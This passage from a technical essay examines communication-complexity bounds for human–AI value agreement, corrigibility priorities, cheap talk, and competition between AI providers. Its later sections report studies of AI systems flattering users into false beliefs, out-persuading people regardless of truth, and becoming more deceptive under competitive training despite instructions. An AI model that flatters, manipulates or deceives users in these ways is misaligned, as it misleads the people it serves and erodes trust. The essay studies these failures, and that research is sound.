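except with probability less than δ_j. With five objectives and 100 agents, there are 4,950 pairs and so 24,750 comparisons.

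Agreeing on every objective is stricter than agreeing on an overall score. Suppose Alice rates a reply 0.9 for honesty and 0.3 for harmlessness, while Rob rates it 0.3 and 0.9. Both average 0.6, but their ratings differ by 0.6 on each objective. The criterion also requires the AI systems to agree with each other, which may be unnecessary for someone who only wants each AI to agree with its user.

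To see how the formulas behave, suppose we describe Alice's values with 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether she minds delays and whether she likes blunt criticism. There are 2²⁰ possible profiles, so D = 1,048,576. Alice knows her profile, but Rob does not. For each profile, f is how well a particular reply would suit someone with those values.

### Talking until one prior fits

Nayebi's algorithm handles the objectives one at a time. The agents pass their current expectations around a network, and each listener rules out the states that are inconsistent with what it has heard. After each round, a procedure checks whether a single prior could explain all the agents' posteriors. The agents keep exchanging messages until there is such a prior, then adopt it as their common prior and run Aaronson's protocol.

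According to Nayebi's main theorem, the agents will agree on everything, with total failure probability at most δ, after

O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)) messages.

Here D is the size of the largest state space, and ε is the smallest tolerance.

The first term covers the messages needed to find a common prior. A partition of D states can split fewer than D times, so the partitions of N agents can split fewer than ND times in total. Nayebi allows on the order of N messages for each split, because information about a disagreement may have to cross the whole network. The total is therefore on the order of N²D messages for each objective.

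The second term bounds the number of messages Aaronson's protocol needs. In the worst network, a message may have to cross about N links, and Aaronson's bound for N agents then grows with N³. Agents must compare estimates across about N² pairs and M objectives, so each comparison can fail with a probability of at most about δ/(MN²) if the total failure probability is to stay below δ. Nayebi uses a form of Aaronson's bound with δ² where the original has δ, which makes the term a valid but loose limit for this phase. With the original, the same steps give M²N⁵/(ε²δ) instead of M³N⁷/(ε²δ²). For two agents, five objectives and ε = δ = 0.1, that lowers the term from 160 million to 800,000, before constant factors.

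The theorem covers agents who can announce exact numbers and have unlimited computing power. Nayebi proves the same bound for agents who send only "high", "medium" or "low", and a far larger bound for agents with limited computing power.

### A first phase that may never end

The first term depends on the lemma that disagreement always leads to new learning, and this lemma can fail without a common prior. Suppose Alice gives a plan a 0.9 chance of being good, Rob gives it 0.1, and neither has any private information. The procedure finds no prior that fits both of them, so the algorithm has them talk again. They repeat the same two numbers and fail the same test each round. No number of messages would be enough, even though N²D is only 8 in this case.

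Nayebi's upper bound therefore needs an extra condition on the priors, for example that the agents would have the same posteriors if they pooled everything they know. Even that condition is not enough if the agents only announce expectations. The pair who kept announcing 0.9 and 0.1 about their coin flips never revealed the flips themselves, which would have settled the question.

The common prior that the procedure constructs can also understate the risk that the agents will disagree. Aaronson's guarantee allows for failure with probability δ, measured under that prior. In the earlier emergency example, emergencies have probability 0 under the constructed prior, so the agents agree with probability 1 under it, although both of them assign a 1% chance to ending up 0.8 apart.

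### A million profiles and twenty bits

For Alice's value profile, the first term of the upper bound is 4 × 1,048,576, or about 4.2 million messages. But Alice can send her profile in 20 bits. Rob then knows the state, so they agree exactly, whatever their priors, as long as Rob had not ruled out her actual profile.

If they only need to agree about one reply, Alice can do it even faster by sending the value of f, which she knows. Six bits are enough to state a number between 0 and 1 to within 0.01. For four or more replies, reading out the 20-bit profile takes fewer bits than sending each value separately, and the same 20 bits would also cover a thousand replies.

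The shortcut works even if Alice doesn't know everything. A partition of D states has at most D cells, so any agent can name its own cell in at most log₂ D bits. Once all the agents have done this, they have the same information. For two agents and a million states, that takes at most 40 bits. Whenever Nayebi's first phase succeeds, full disclosure would have done at least as well, and the amount of communication would depend on log D instead of D.

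So in the upper bound, D measures how many times the agents' partitions could split if each useful message ruled out as little as possible, not how much the agents know. Some conversations are that slow. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis give examples in which people repeat themselves for any chosen number of steps. But these conversations are slow because people announce only their expectations. For the value profile, no splits are needed. Alice has D cells, one for each profile, and Rob has one, so the total number of cells, c, is D + 1, and Hellman's limit of D − c + 1 splits is zero.

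Announcements of expectations are still worth studying because a person can often say how good a reply is without being able to list everything the judgment depends on. If Alice cannot put her 20 features into words, Rob has to infer them from her ratings, which may take many more messages. The number of messages then depends on what Rob can learn about the features from her ratings, and the number of possible profiles does not determine that.

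In a talk in June 2026, Nayebi still described the upper bound as linear in D and added that D is usually exponentially large in practice. Twenty features give about a million states and 40 give about a trillion, so the number of messages could be very large if each state may require one. Measured in bits, however, the length of the profile only doubles when the number of features doubles.

### Three lower bounds

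Nayebi also gives three lower bounds, each of which holds for some choice of objectives and priors. They therefore show that hard cases exist, but not that a typical person and AI would face one.

The most general bound is that *any* protocol needs at least order

MN² log(1/ε) bits.

The proof extends Aaronson's example of two people who must estimate the sum of their numbers. For each objective, each of the N agents has a new number, and f is the scaled sum of these numbers. Knowing the numbers for one objective does not help with any other, so the agents must start again for each of the M objectives. For one human, one AI and one objective, M and N are constants, and the bound is of order log(1/ε), which is Aaronson's lower bound. It does not contain D and is consistent with Alice stating her rating in six bits.

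The next bound is for what Nayebi calls *smooth* protocols. Two agents could agree on the expected value of f while having very different pictures of the world. A smooth protocol rules this out by requiring their probabilities for the states to be closer together at the end than they were at the start. The required communication is then at least order

MN²(ν + log(1/ε)) bits,

where ν is the prior distance.

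This makes almost no difference, though Nayebi calls it a strict improvement. The theorem assumes that ν is at most 1, and log₂(1/ε) is at least 1 for any ε up to 1/2. Adding ν therefore at most doubles the expression, and bounds of this kind are stated only up to constant factors. With ε = 0.01, the expression in brackets rises from 6.6 to at most 7.6.

Only the last bound contains D. It is at least order

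MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits

and it requires several conditions:

- The states form a connected network. One can get from any state to any other through a chain of cells, alternating between agents.
- The network is tight, meaning that there is only one such chain between any two states.
- No single bit may change the odds between two states by more than a fixed factor β.
- The agents must first establish a common prior, by satisfying certain equations between their odds that come from Hellman and Samet, and only then agree on f.

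Nayebi (2025) proves this bound by linking all D states in a chain. The two agents' odds differ a little at each link, and these differences multiply along the chain, so the logarithm of the total gap is of order Dν. Each bit can reduce that logarithm by at most log β, so closing the gap takes order Dν bits.

For a state space as large as Alice's, with ν = 0.5, the agents' odds for the two ends of the chain would differ by a factor with roughly 200,000 digits. The D in this bound therefore reflects how extreme the priors can be in the worst case. Like the D in the upper bound, it does not measure how much the agents have to say.

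The limit on how much a single bit can change the odds also excludes most plain statements. When Alice says "low" in the card game, Bob can rule out the 3 and the 4, which changes the odds by an infinite factor. Reading out a value profile breaks the limit in the same way. Nayebi argues that the limit is realistic because people and AI systems usually change their beliefs gradually.

But gradual learning does not have to be slow. Suppose each of Alice's answers gets through correctly with probability 3/4, so that no bit changes the odds by more than a factor of 3. If she sends each answer 41 times and Rob takes the majority answer, he gets all 20 features right more than 99% of the time. That takes 820 bits, while the expression in the bound with D comes to about two million. Rob would need much longer only if his prior gave extreme odds against her actual profile.

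A more serious problem is that, by Hellman and Samet's result on tight partitions, the beliefs of agents who meet Nayebi's conditions already fit a common prior before anyone speaks. The algorithm would find that prior on its first attempt and move on to Aaronson's protocol, which needs a number of messages that does not depend on D. The original priors may still be far apart, but the agents can agree in the algorithm's sense without closing that gap. The term Dν thus seems to count messages they do not need to exchange.

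The table compares the formulas for Alice's profile, with two agents, one objective, ε = δ = 0.1 and ν = 0.5. It leaves out constant factors, so only the rough sizes are meaningful.

| Formula | What it covers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| MN² log(1/ε) | Least for any protocol, in the worst case | 13 bits |
| MN²(ν + log(1/ε)) | Least for smooth protocols, in the worst case | 15 bits |
| MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) | Least under the four conditions, in the worst case | 2.1 million bits |
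| MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) | Enough for Nayebi's algorithm, if its first phase succeeds | 5.5 million messages |
| log₂ D | Enough for Alice to read out her profile | 20 bits |

Nayebi describes the upper and lower bounds as closely matching for the protocols that the third formula covers. They match because both contain D, which in each case comes from how the agents are supposed to talk. Without D, the gap between the bounds is about as wide as it was in Aaronson's work.

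### Whether every pair has to pay

All three lower bounds contain N², which reflects the number of pairs of agents. The agents in the proof can share the work of communicating, but if every pair had to communicate separately, doubling the number of raters would quadruple the communication needed for agreement.

Suppose 100 agents each have a number between 0 and 1/2, and f is the total, as in the proof of the general bound. They want their estimates to be within 0.01 of each other. It takes about 5.6 bits to locate a number between 0 and 1 to within 0.01. Counting that many bits for each of the 4,950 pairs gives about 28,000 bits.

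One agent can act as a hub. The other 99 each send it their number, rounded to 13 bits. The hub adds up all the numbers and sends each agent the total, rounded to 14 bits. The combined rounding error in the total is less than 0.005, so any two agents' estimates are within 0.01 of each other. This takes 99 × 27 = 2,673 bits, less than a tenth of the figure from counting pairs. As N grows, the number of bits rises only slightly faster than N.

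If one message can reach everybody, the agents do not need a hub either. In Nayebi's description of the exchange, the agents broadcast their messages, so six bits from each would be enough, or 600 bits in total.

The example also violates Nayebi's own requirement that every objective lie between 0 and 1, because its total can reach N/2, which is 50 for 100 agents. Dividing by 50 corrects the range, but then no agent's number can change f by more than 0.01. All agents start with the same expectation for the others' numbers, so their estimates are within 0.01 of each other before they exchange any bits. Aaronson's two-agent version stays within the range because its two numbers are each at most 1/2.

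These calculations undermine the proof of the factor N², but they don't rule out such a bound, because some other function may still require every pair to communicate. They make no difference for one human and one AI, where N² is a constant. They matter more for a company with thousands of raters, who can send their ratings to one place instead of discussing them with each other. The online record of Nayebi's November 2025 technical report lists no revision or comment, and the 2026 talk still presents the amount of communication as growing with the number of pairs.

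### What "no free lunch" depends on

Nayebi draws a "no free lunch" principle from these bounds, that encoding "all human values" is "inherently intractable". Only the factor M in this argument survives the checks above. To agree on M unrelated quantities, a person and an AI must exchange at least order M log(1/ε) bits, however clever they are and however fast they can calculate.

Agreement does not become intractable just because the number of bits grows in proportion to M. With ε = 0.01, each objective takes about seven bits, so 1,000 objectives take about 7,000. If Alice answered a yes-or-no question every ten seconds, she would finish in under 20 hours. That is a lot to ask of a user, but a company that pays people to rate answers could manage it.

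Agreement takes too many messages to be feasible when the number of objectives, M, is itself exponentially large. In Nayebi's example, M is of the same order as D, which the talk describes as one objective per state. With a million objectives, Alice would have to answer questions day and night for more than two years.

However, having one objective per state does not by itself require this much communication. Suppose we define an objective for each of the 1,048,576 possible value profiles, which is 1 if Alice has that profile and 0 otherwise. The formula gives several million bits, but Alice's 20-bit description settles every objective. This does not contradict the lower bound, because its proof gives each objective a separate state space with new, unrelated numbers, whereas the objectives in this example all depend on the same 20 facts.

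Agreeing on many objectives takes much more communication only if Alice's verdicts are independent. Suppose there are a million situations, and as far as Rob can tell, Alice's judgment of what is right in each one is a separate coin flip. Rob then needs at least a million bits to learn all her verdicts, whatever protocol they use. The state must now describe her whole list of verdicts, so there are 2 to the power of a million possible states instead of a million.

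Whether agreeing on all human values is intractable therefore depends on how much those values depend on a few shared factors. If 20 features determine Alice's verdicts in 1,000 situations, she can tell Rob all of them in 20 bits, but if every verdict is independent, she needs 1,000. Most people are probably somewhere in between. For example, if the features determine 950 of the verdicts and the other 50 follow no pattern, 70 bits are enough, provided Rob knows which situations are the exceptions.

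Which of these cases is closest to human values is a question about people, and the theorem can't settle it because its proof uses objectives and priors chosen to make agreement hard. We have reason to expect a good deal of shared structure, since somebody who hates being lied to by a colleague will usually hate being lied to by a doctor too. But general principles leave out many exceptions, and a small one may be what matters in a dangerous situation.

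How much Alice must tell Rob also depends on what Rob already knows. Suppose it can predict each of her 1,000 independent yes-or-no verdicts with 99% confidence. Alice then only has to point out the exceptions, which takes about 81 bits on average with a good code. The relevant quantity is the *entropy* of her verdicts, which is roughly the number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions Rob would need to ask. Nayebi allows for this by applying the principle to sets of values that are "exponentially large or high-entropy". A model trained on a great deal of human writing may start with much of the entropy already removed, because other people have supplied information that Alice would otherwise have to give.

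M is the number of separate things the designer insists on agreeing about, not a fixed property of a person's values. If one writes everything Alice cares about as a single function that gives each state an overall score, then M = 1, and the general lower bound for her and Rob returns to order log(1/ε). Her values are as complex as before, but Rob has to match her on only one number. The example of honesty and harmlessness shows how much they can still disagree on the separate objectives when their totals match.

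### A small set of agreed values

Nayebi recommends that designers compress the list of objectives, delegate some of them, or disclose them gradually as they become relevant, instead of specifying everything in advance. Gradual disclosure works well for Alice's profile. If only three of her 20 features affect a train booking, Rob can ask about those three now and ask about the others when another task depends on them.

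The AAAI paper leaves open which small set of values most people could accept and would also keep an AI safe. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes one for *corrigibility*, the property of letting people correct an AI or shut it down. It has five parts, in order of priority:

1. deferring to the human
2. preserving the human's access to the off switch
3. telling the truth
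4. having a low impact on the world
5. doing the task well.

Each part has its own utility function, and the weights are far enough apart that a lower priority can never outweigh a higher one. Suppose the AI gains at most 1 point for doing the task perfectly and always loses at least 2 points for overriding the human. Overriding the human then always loses more than the task can gain. This works only because the task reward has an upper limit. Nayebi proves that an agent with these priorities is corrigible in a version of the *off-switch game*, a model of an AI that can act on its own or leave the decision to a human who may switch it off. The guarantees extend to settings with many steps where the agents see only part of what is going on.

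This reduces M to five, but each of the five objectives can still be complex. When an AI agent is freeing up disk space, whether deleting a folder has a low impact depends on what it contains and whether the user still needs it. Doing the task well may depend on all 20 features of her profile. A short list of objectives can therefore leave nearly as much uncertainty about her values as a long one.

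The priorities make some of this uncertainty matter less. If Rob is wrong about which folder Alice wants to keep but still waits for her approval, she can stop the deletion. This works even though they haven't agreed on the value of every file, but it does require them to agree that Rob should wait, which is itself a value judgment. People who want an AI to refuse harmful orders, or to act in an emergency when nobody answers, may not put deference first.

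## What changes when a party does not report honestly

Nayebi lists truth-telling third among the safety values, but the agreement theorems already assume it. In the proofs, every message is the speaker's true expectation, and the listener interprets it that way.

### Where the proofs rely on honesty

In the four-card game, suppose the card is the 3, which is black. Alice knows that it is the 3 or the 4, so she says the probability that it is red is 1/2. Bob knows only that it is not the 4, so he should say 1/3. Instead he says 1, as he would if he had seen the 4. Alice believes him and also says 1. From her reply, Bob learns that the card is the 3 or the 4, so he now knows it is the 3. Both have announced 1, but Alice is certain that the card is red and Bob is certain that it is black.

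Aaronson's limit of 1/(δε²) messages also depends on honesty. The proof requires Bob's new opinions to average out to the number Alice has just announced, which happens only if she announces what she really expects. If she can announce any number, the two can keep announcing very different numbers without either learning anything.

A false report does no harm if the listener can decode it. If Bob always announced 1 minus his true expectation, and Alice knew this, she could recover his expectation by subtracting his report from 1. The listener loses information when the speaker sends the same message in states that an honest speaker would distinguish, and a speaker whose aims differ from the listener's often has a reason to do that. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the agreement protocols as protocols for cooperative agents.

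### How much a biased adviser can say

Game theorists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and that nobody can check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) works out how much a well-informed sender can convey this way to a receiver whose decision affects them both. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) goes through the simplest case. The state θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the sender knows it. The receiver chooses a number a and loses (a − θ)². The sender loses (a − θ − b)², and so wants the receiver to choose θ + b, where b is the sender's bias.

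Suppose Alice asks a shopping assistant how much to spend on a laptop, up to $1,000. The assistant knows the best amount for her, but it earns a commission and would like her to spend $50 more, so b = 0.05. If Alice believed its figure, the assistant would add $50. If she subtracted $50 to correct for this, it would add $100, and so on. She therefore cannot trust an exact figure.

She can trust a vague one, because exaggerating would then mean moving up a whole category, which might make her spend more than even the assistant wants. Sobel and Crawford proved that in every equilibrium, the sender in effect reveals only which of several intervals contains θ. At the boundary between two intervals, the sender must be indifferent between them. Its preferred number, θ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the receiver's two choices, which are the midpoints of the intervals. This makes each interval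 4b longer than the one below it. If the shortest has length ℓ, n intervals fill the range when

nℓ + 2n(n − 1)b = 1.

Since ℓ must be positive, n messages can have different meanings only if 2n(n − 1)b < 1.

With a bias of $50, the assistant can say "low" for amounts up to $133, "medium" up to $467 and "high" above that. Alice then spends $67, $300 or $733. If the best amount is $100, the assistant wants her to spend $150. It does better by saying "low" than "medium", since $67 is closer to $150 than $300 is.

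| Bias b | Most messages with different meanings | Most bits they can carry | Typical error in the receiver's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 2.8 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 1.6 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.29 |

In the last row, only one message is possible, so Alice learns nothing by asking. Even in the first row, the typical error is nearly six times the bias.

An honest assistant could bring Alice within 0.1 of the right amount by choosing among five messages. With b = 0.05, a choice among three messages leaves her more than 0.1 away in 47% of cases, and repeating them tells her nothing new. The conflict of aims therefore limits what they can communicate, however many messages they exchange.

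The assistant is also worse off, because its average loss is Alice's average squared error plus b². It would do better if it could commit to reporting exact figures honestly. But even when the sender's and receiver's interests don't conflict, there is an equilibrium in which the sender's messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them.

How much the sender can credibly say depends on what the sender and receiver disagree about. Wolitzky gives an example, due to Chakraborty and Harbaugh, of a seller with two products who only wants to sell one of them and does not care which. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. The buyer gains too. Similarly, an AI that only wanted its user to approve some plan could credibly say which of two plans was better, but not whether either was good.

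### Whether longer conversations help

Aumann and Hart (2003) proved in *Long Cheap Talk* that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message, even when only one side has private information. One method is a *joint lottery*, in which both sides send random messages at the same time. Together, the messages work like a coin toss that neither side can control, and the result decides how the conversation continues.

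Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in 2004 that three stages of talk can make both sides better off in Sobel and Crawford's model. Goltsman and colleagues proved in 2009 that no other way of communicating, even with a neutral mediator, does better if the conflict is not too large.

Given both sides' incentives, no exchange, however long, can bring the average squared error below b(1 − b)/3. In the shopping example, with a bias of $50, a longer exchange would therefore reduce Alice's typical error of about $126 by less than 40 cents. With b = 0.25, where a single message is useless, a longer exchange could reduce the typical error from 0.29 to 0.25 at best.

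### An AI that echoes the user

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users. Training on human feedback encourages it, because people often give higher ratings to replies they agree with. If Alice rates a plan at 0.9, a sycophantic Rob rates it at 0.9 too, and their announcements agree after one exchange. But Rob would have matched any number, so the match isn't evidence that the plan is good or that Rob will act on her values.

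It does more harm if Alice takes Rob's agreement as evidence. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulate a Bayesian user who starts out undecided about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round goes as follows:

1. The user states one of the two views, choosing each with the probability she currently gives it.
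2. The bot looks at two new facts, each of which points to the truth with probability 3/5.
3. With probability π, the bot replies sycophantically, with whichever claim best supports what she has just said, true or not. Otherwise, it passes on one of the two facts at random.
4. The user updates her belief.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π and counted how many users became at least 99% confident of the falsehood at some point. A user who trusts the bot reaches that confidence only after hearing twelve more misleading claims than correct ones.

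With an impartial bot, this almost never happened. It happened significantly more often when π was just 0.1, and in half of all conversations when every reply was sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 study that put π at 0.5 to 0.7 for the leading models of the time. A bot that made up claims at random misled users less often than a sycophantic one, because its errors did not depend on the user's opinions.

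Restricting the bot to true facts helps but does not solve the problem. If a user states the false view, an impartial bot gives her a misleading fact 40% of the time. A truthful sycophant can give her one whenever at least one of its two facts is misleading, which happens 64% of the time. She may therefore grow more confident in the false view even though everything the bot tells her is true.

Warning users helps more. In another version, the user knew that the bot might be sycophantic and estimated π as she went along. She was misled much less often, but when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, she was still misled significantly more often than with an impartial bot. Above 0.5, the flattery was easy to detect. The truthful sycophant misled warned users more than the one that made things up did, probably because selective use of facts is harder to recognise than fabrication.

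The bot is therefore mainly a danger to users who misjudge it. A Bayesian whose model of the bot is correct will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the values of π she considered possible. But even a small increase in how often this happens affects many people when a billion use chatbots.

The same kind of echoing occurs in real conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the chats of people who had developed delusions while talking to chatbots. The chatbots summarised what the user had said in 36.3% of their messages, and in 37.5% they said that the user or the user's ideas had grand significance. These people are not typical users, and the logs alone are not enough to establish that flattery caused the delusions.

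### An AI that persuades the user

The gap can also close because the user's views change. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

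The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They had chosen the topics, done paid research and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. In the first two experiments, 48% of the people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

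Suppose Alice starts at 40 and the AI argues for 100. If she moves to 53, the gap shrinks from 60 points to 47, and by Nayebi's criterion they are closer to agreement. But the AI has learned nothing about what she wants, and it would have argued for the opposite if instructed to.

The agreement proofs assume that listeners cannot foresee which way their opinions will move. Here, anyone who knew the AI's instructions could predict the direction. Ideal Bayesians who knew that the AI would argue for the proposal regardless of the facts would take that into account, and on average would not move towards the proposal unless the evidence was stronger than they had expected. It may have been, since the debaters had picked proposals that they thought they could defend well.

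Hackenburg and colleagues trace the AI's advantage mainly to how much information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When they restricted the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Whether people felt that a persuader had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much of what the persuader said was inaccurate.

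Most of the change did not last. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a brief effect may be enough if the person has to decide at once. In the final experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

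### People who misreport

The agreement proofs require Alice to be honest too. If she tells a scheduling system how much she minds night shifts, and wants fewer of them than the system would consider fair, she is the sender in the cheap-talk model. She has a reason to exaggerate, so the system has a reason to discount what she says. The same limit on the number of messages then restricts what the system can learn about her.

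People who rate AI answers for a company may have a similar incentive. Suppose five raters think the right score for an answer is 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 respectively, and the company trains its model on the average, 0.5. The rater who favours 0.6 can raise the average to 0.58 by reporting 1 instead. If the company used the median, the result would stay at 0.5, and no rater could bring it closer to their own view by misreporting. But the median also does not reflect how strongly anyone feels.

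Alice may also have good reason to keep her opinion to herself. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, the sycophantic bot can flatter the user only because she says what she thinks. If she stated a view at random, the bot could not choose claims to suit her real opinion, and would mislead her no more often than the bot that made up claims at random. Stating her values honestly would help a cooperative AI learn them, but a sycophantic AI could also use them to choose what to say.

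### Competition between misaligned providers

Collina and colleagues ask in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* whether a user can get good advice from AI providers who all want something different from what she wants. They assume that some weighted mix of the providers' utilities is close to hers. In symbols, there are weights w₁, …, w_k that are never negative and add up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action a and state y,

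|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

Here U₁ to U_k are the providers' utilities, u is the user's, and ε measures how far the weighted mix of the providers' utilities is from u. Nobody needs to know the weights.

The main example is a doctor who consults models made by drug companies. Suppose two companies each make one drug, and each values the patient's health as the doctor does but adds 0.2 if she prescribes its own drug. If the two companies' values are averaged, either drug gets a bonus of 0.1. Subtracting that constant leaves exactly the doctor's values, so ε = 0, even though neither company's values match hers.

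In the version with the fewest assumptions, each provider first commits to a way of conversing, as it does when it releases a trained model. The doctor then tests all the models and uses only the one that serves her best. Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium, her expected utility is at most 2ε below what she would get from a perfectly aligned provider.

To see why, suppose the doctor gets less than that. Any provider could then win her over by offering the advice an aligned provider would give. In an equilibrium no provider wants to switch, so each must like the present outcome at least as much as the one aligned advice would produce. The weighted mix of their utilities must therefore be at least as high under the present outcome. Since the mix is within ε of the doctor's own utility, she is at most 2ε worse off than with aligned advice, which contradicts the assumption.

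She can also consult every model each time. The same guarantee then holds if an aligned model could always lead her to the best action. A third version requires only that an aligned model could give her a good estimate of each action's value. But she must then report her own expectations honestly, and the guarantee weakens as the estimates get worse.

Having advisers with opposite biases is not enough, as Collina and colleagues show with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the two lawyers' utilities add up exactly to the judge's. If each lawyer plans as though the other did not exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, and the defence lawyer reveals just enough to get half of the guilty acquitted. The judge is right 2/3 of the time, which is no better than convicting everyone. The guarantee requires the lawyers to respond to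 each other. (Debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, also relies on rivalry.)

The experiments mostly test whether a good mix exists. For films, Collina and colleagues used average human ratings as the target and created the providers by giving a language model 100 differently worded prompts. The best mix's average squared error was about 71% lower than the best single provider's. For 1,000 ethical scenarios, it was about 52% lower, but a language model also stood in for the human. On American opinion polls, mixes of up to nine models generally matched individual people's answers better than any single model. These results measure average error, while the theorem's ε has to cover the worst case among the outcomes that matter.

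They also simulated the competition itself, with up to six providers and a few states and actions. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and going from one provider to two often helped a good deal.

### When competition fails the user

A bias that all the providers share does not cancel out. Suppose the doctor can also prescribe nothing. Both companies favour drugs over no treatment, so every mix of the two does too. The smallest possible ε is then 0.05, and she could lose up to 0.1.

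Adding providers helps if they all aim at the user's utility and their errors are independent, but many may be needed. With ten actions and 1,000 states, the formula in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* requires about 645 providers to achieve ε = 0.1 with 95% confidence. Fewer may be enough in practice. But providers that train their models on similar text and ratings are unlikely to make independent errors. For example, their models may all be sycophantic.

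The user must also be able to tell which model serves her best. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for the approval of simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. This happened even when El and Zou told the models to stay truthful. The result is compatible with the theorem because these audiences rewarded what appealed to them, while the doctor chooses by how well each model's advice serves her. The people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so many real users may be more like El and Zou's audiences than the doctor.

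It also matters whether the AI's provider commits to fixed behaviour. Collina and colleagues expect that as AI agents adapt more during use, models of cheap talk, which assume no such commitment, may describe them better than models that assume it.

A second paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), studies competition among providers with many different users. If providers can give each user a different model, a similar condition on utilities guarantees every user nearly what an aligned provider could offer using only the information that all the providers share. If each provider must release one model for everyone, the same condition allows equilibria in which the models reveal almost nothing useful. A provider that dislikes what some users would do with a fact may withhold it from everyone. The guarantee therefore favours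 models that adapt to the individual user, but information about a user's opinions also makes it possible to flatter her.

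## What limited computing power does to agreement

Even honest agents with a common prior have to calculate each message, and the limit of 1/(δε²) messages doesn't count that work. Each message is an average of f over every state that the speaker still considers possible. Alice can calculate this in her head with four cards, but if a state consists of 10,000 yes-or-no facts, there are 2^10,000 states, far too many for any computer to go through. As Aaronson notes, a short conversation has little practical relevance if Alice and Bob need billions of years to calculate their messages.

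### Agents who would be Bayesians if they could

Robin Hanson studied agents with limited computing power in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?* (2003). A *Bayesian wannabe* can't calculate its exact expectations, but it understands what they are and tries to estimate them. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same measurements of a bridge and want to know how likely it is to last 50 years. A complete calculation would give them the same answer, but neither has time for it, so they take different shortcuts.

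Hanson proved that, under certain assumptions, two Bayesian wannabes who agree to disagree about f must also disagree about something that is the same in every state of the world, such as the result of a sum. Sharing more facts about the bridge may therefore not settle their disagreement, because part of it is about arithmetic.

Aaronson points out that this theorem doesn't provide a way to reach agreement. Wannabes who make no effort can agree trivially, for example by ignoring all their evidence and both saying 1/3. But if one says 2/3 instead, with just as little justification, no exchange of messages will make them agree. Aaronson therefore needed a standard for a good-faith effort, and chose a very demanding one.

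### Passing for a perfect Bayesian

A hypothetical referee with unlimited computing power sees the true state and the full transcript of a conversation, then guesses whether the speakers were perfect Bayesians or wannabes imitating them. The wannabes pass if, whatever method the referee uses, the probability of answering "perfect" is at most ζ higher for real Bayesians than for them. ζ can be as small as one likes, say 0.00001. Aaronson considers passing this test sufficient for an honest agreement, though perhaps not necessary.

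The agents can use two subroutines. One evaluates f at any state, and the other draws a random state from those that Alice or Bob would consider possible, given what that person initially knows. Alice must be able to draw from Bob's possibilities as well as her own, which Aaronson calls the one debatable assumption. The amount of computation in a conversation is measured by the number of times the agents call these subroutines. Collina and colleagues point out that drawing from the correct distribution may be a hard computation, so each call might be slow.

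Alice can now estimate her expectation of f as a pollster would, by drawing random states and averaging f over them. A poll's sample size depends on the accuracy required and hardly at all on the size of the population. For the same reason, the number of calls in Aaronson's method does not depend on how much the agents know.

### Why the messages need noise

Sampling alone fails the referee's test. Suppose the protocol tells Alice to send "high" if her expectation is above 0.525, and her exact expectation is 0.5250001. Aaronson calls this being on a "knife-edge". She would need tens of trillions of samples to be reasonably sure which side of the threshold she is on. With many facts in each state, the gap can be so small that she would have to evaluate f exponentially many times. A perfect Bayesian always sends the right message, so a wrong message would show the referee that Alice is not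 one.

Everyone, including perfect Bayesians, can solve this by adding a little random noise to their numbers, which only doubles the limit on messages. For ε = 0.1, the noise might reach 0.002 in either direction. If Alice's estimate is off by 1% of that maximum, or 0.00002, she sends each possible number with almost the same probability as before. Even the best referee could gain only about one percentage point from her message.

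The shape of the noise also matters, because when Bob receives a number, he weights each state by how likely Alice would have been to send that number in that state. Aaronson's noise has a triangular distribution, so this weight falls gradually to zero, and a small error in Bob's calculation changes it only slightly. If the noise were spread evenly over a range, the weight would drop abruptly at the edges, and a tiny error could determine whether Bob counted a state at all.

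### Where the exponential cost comes from

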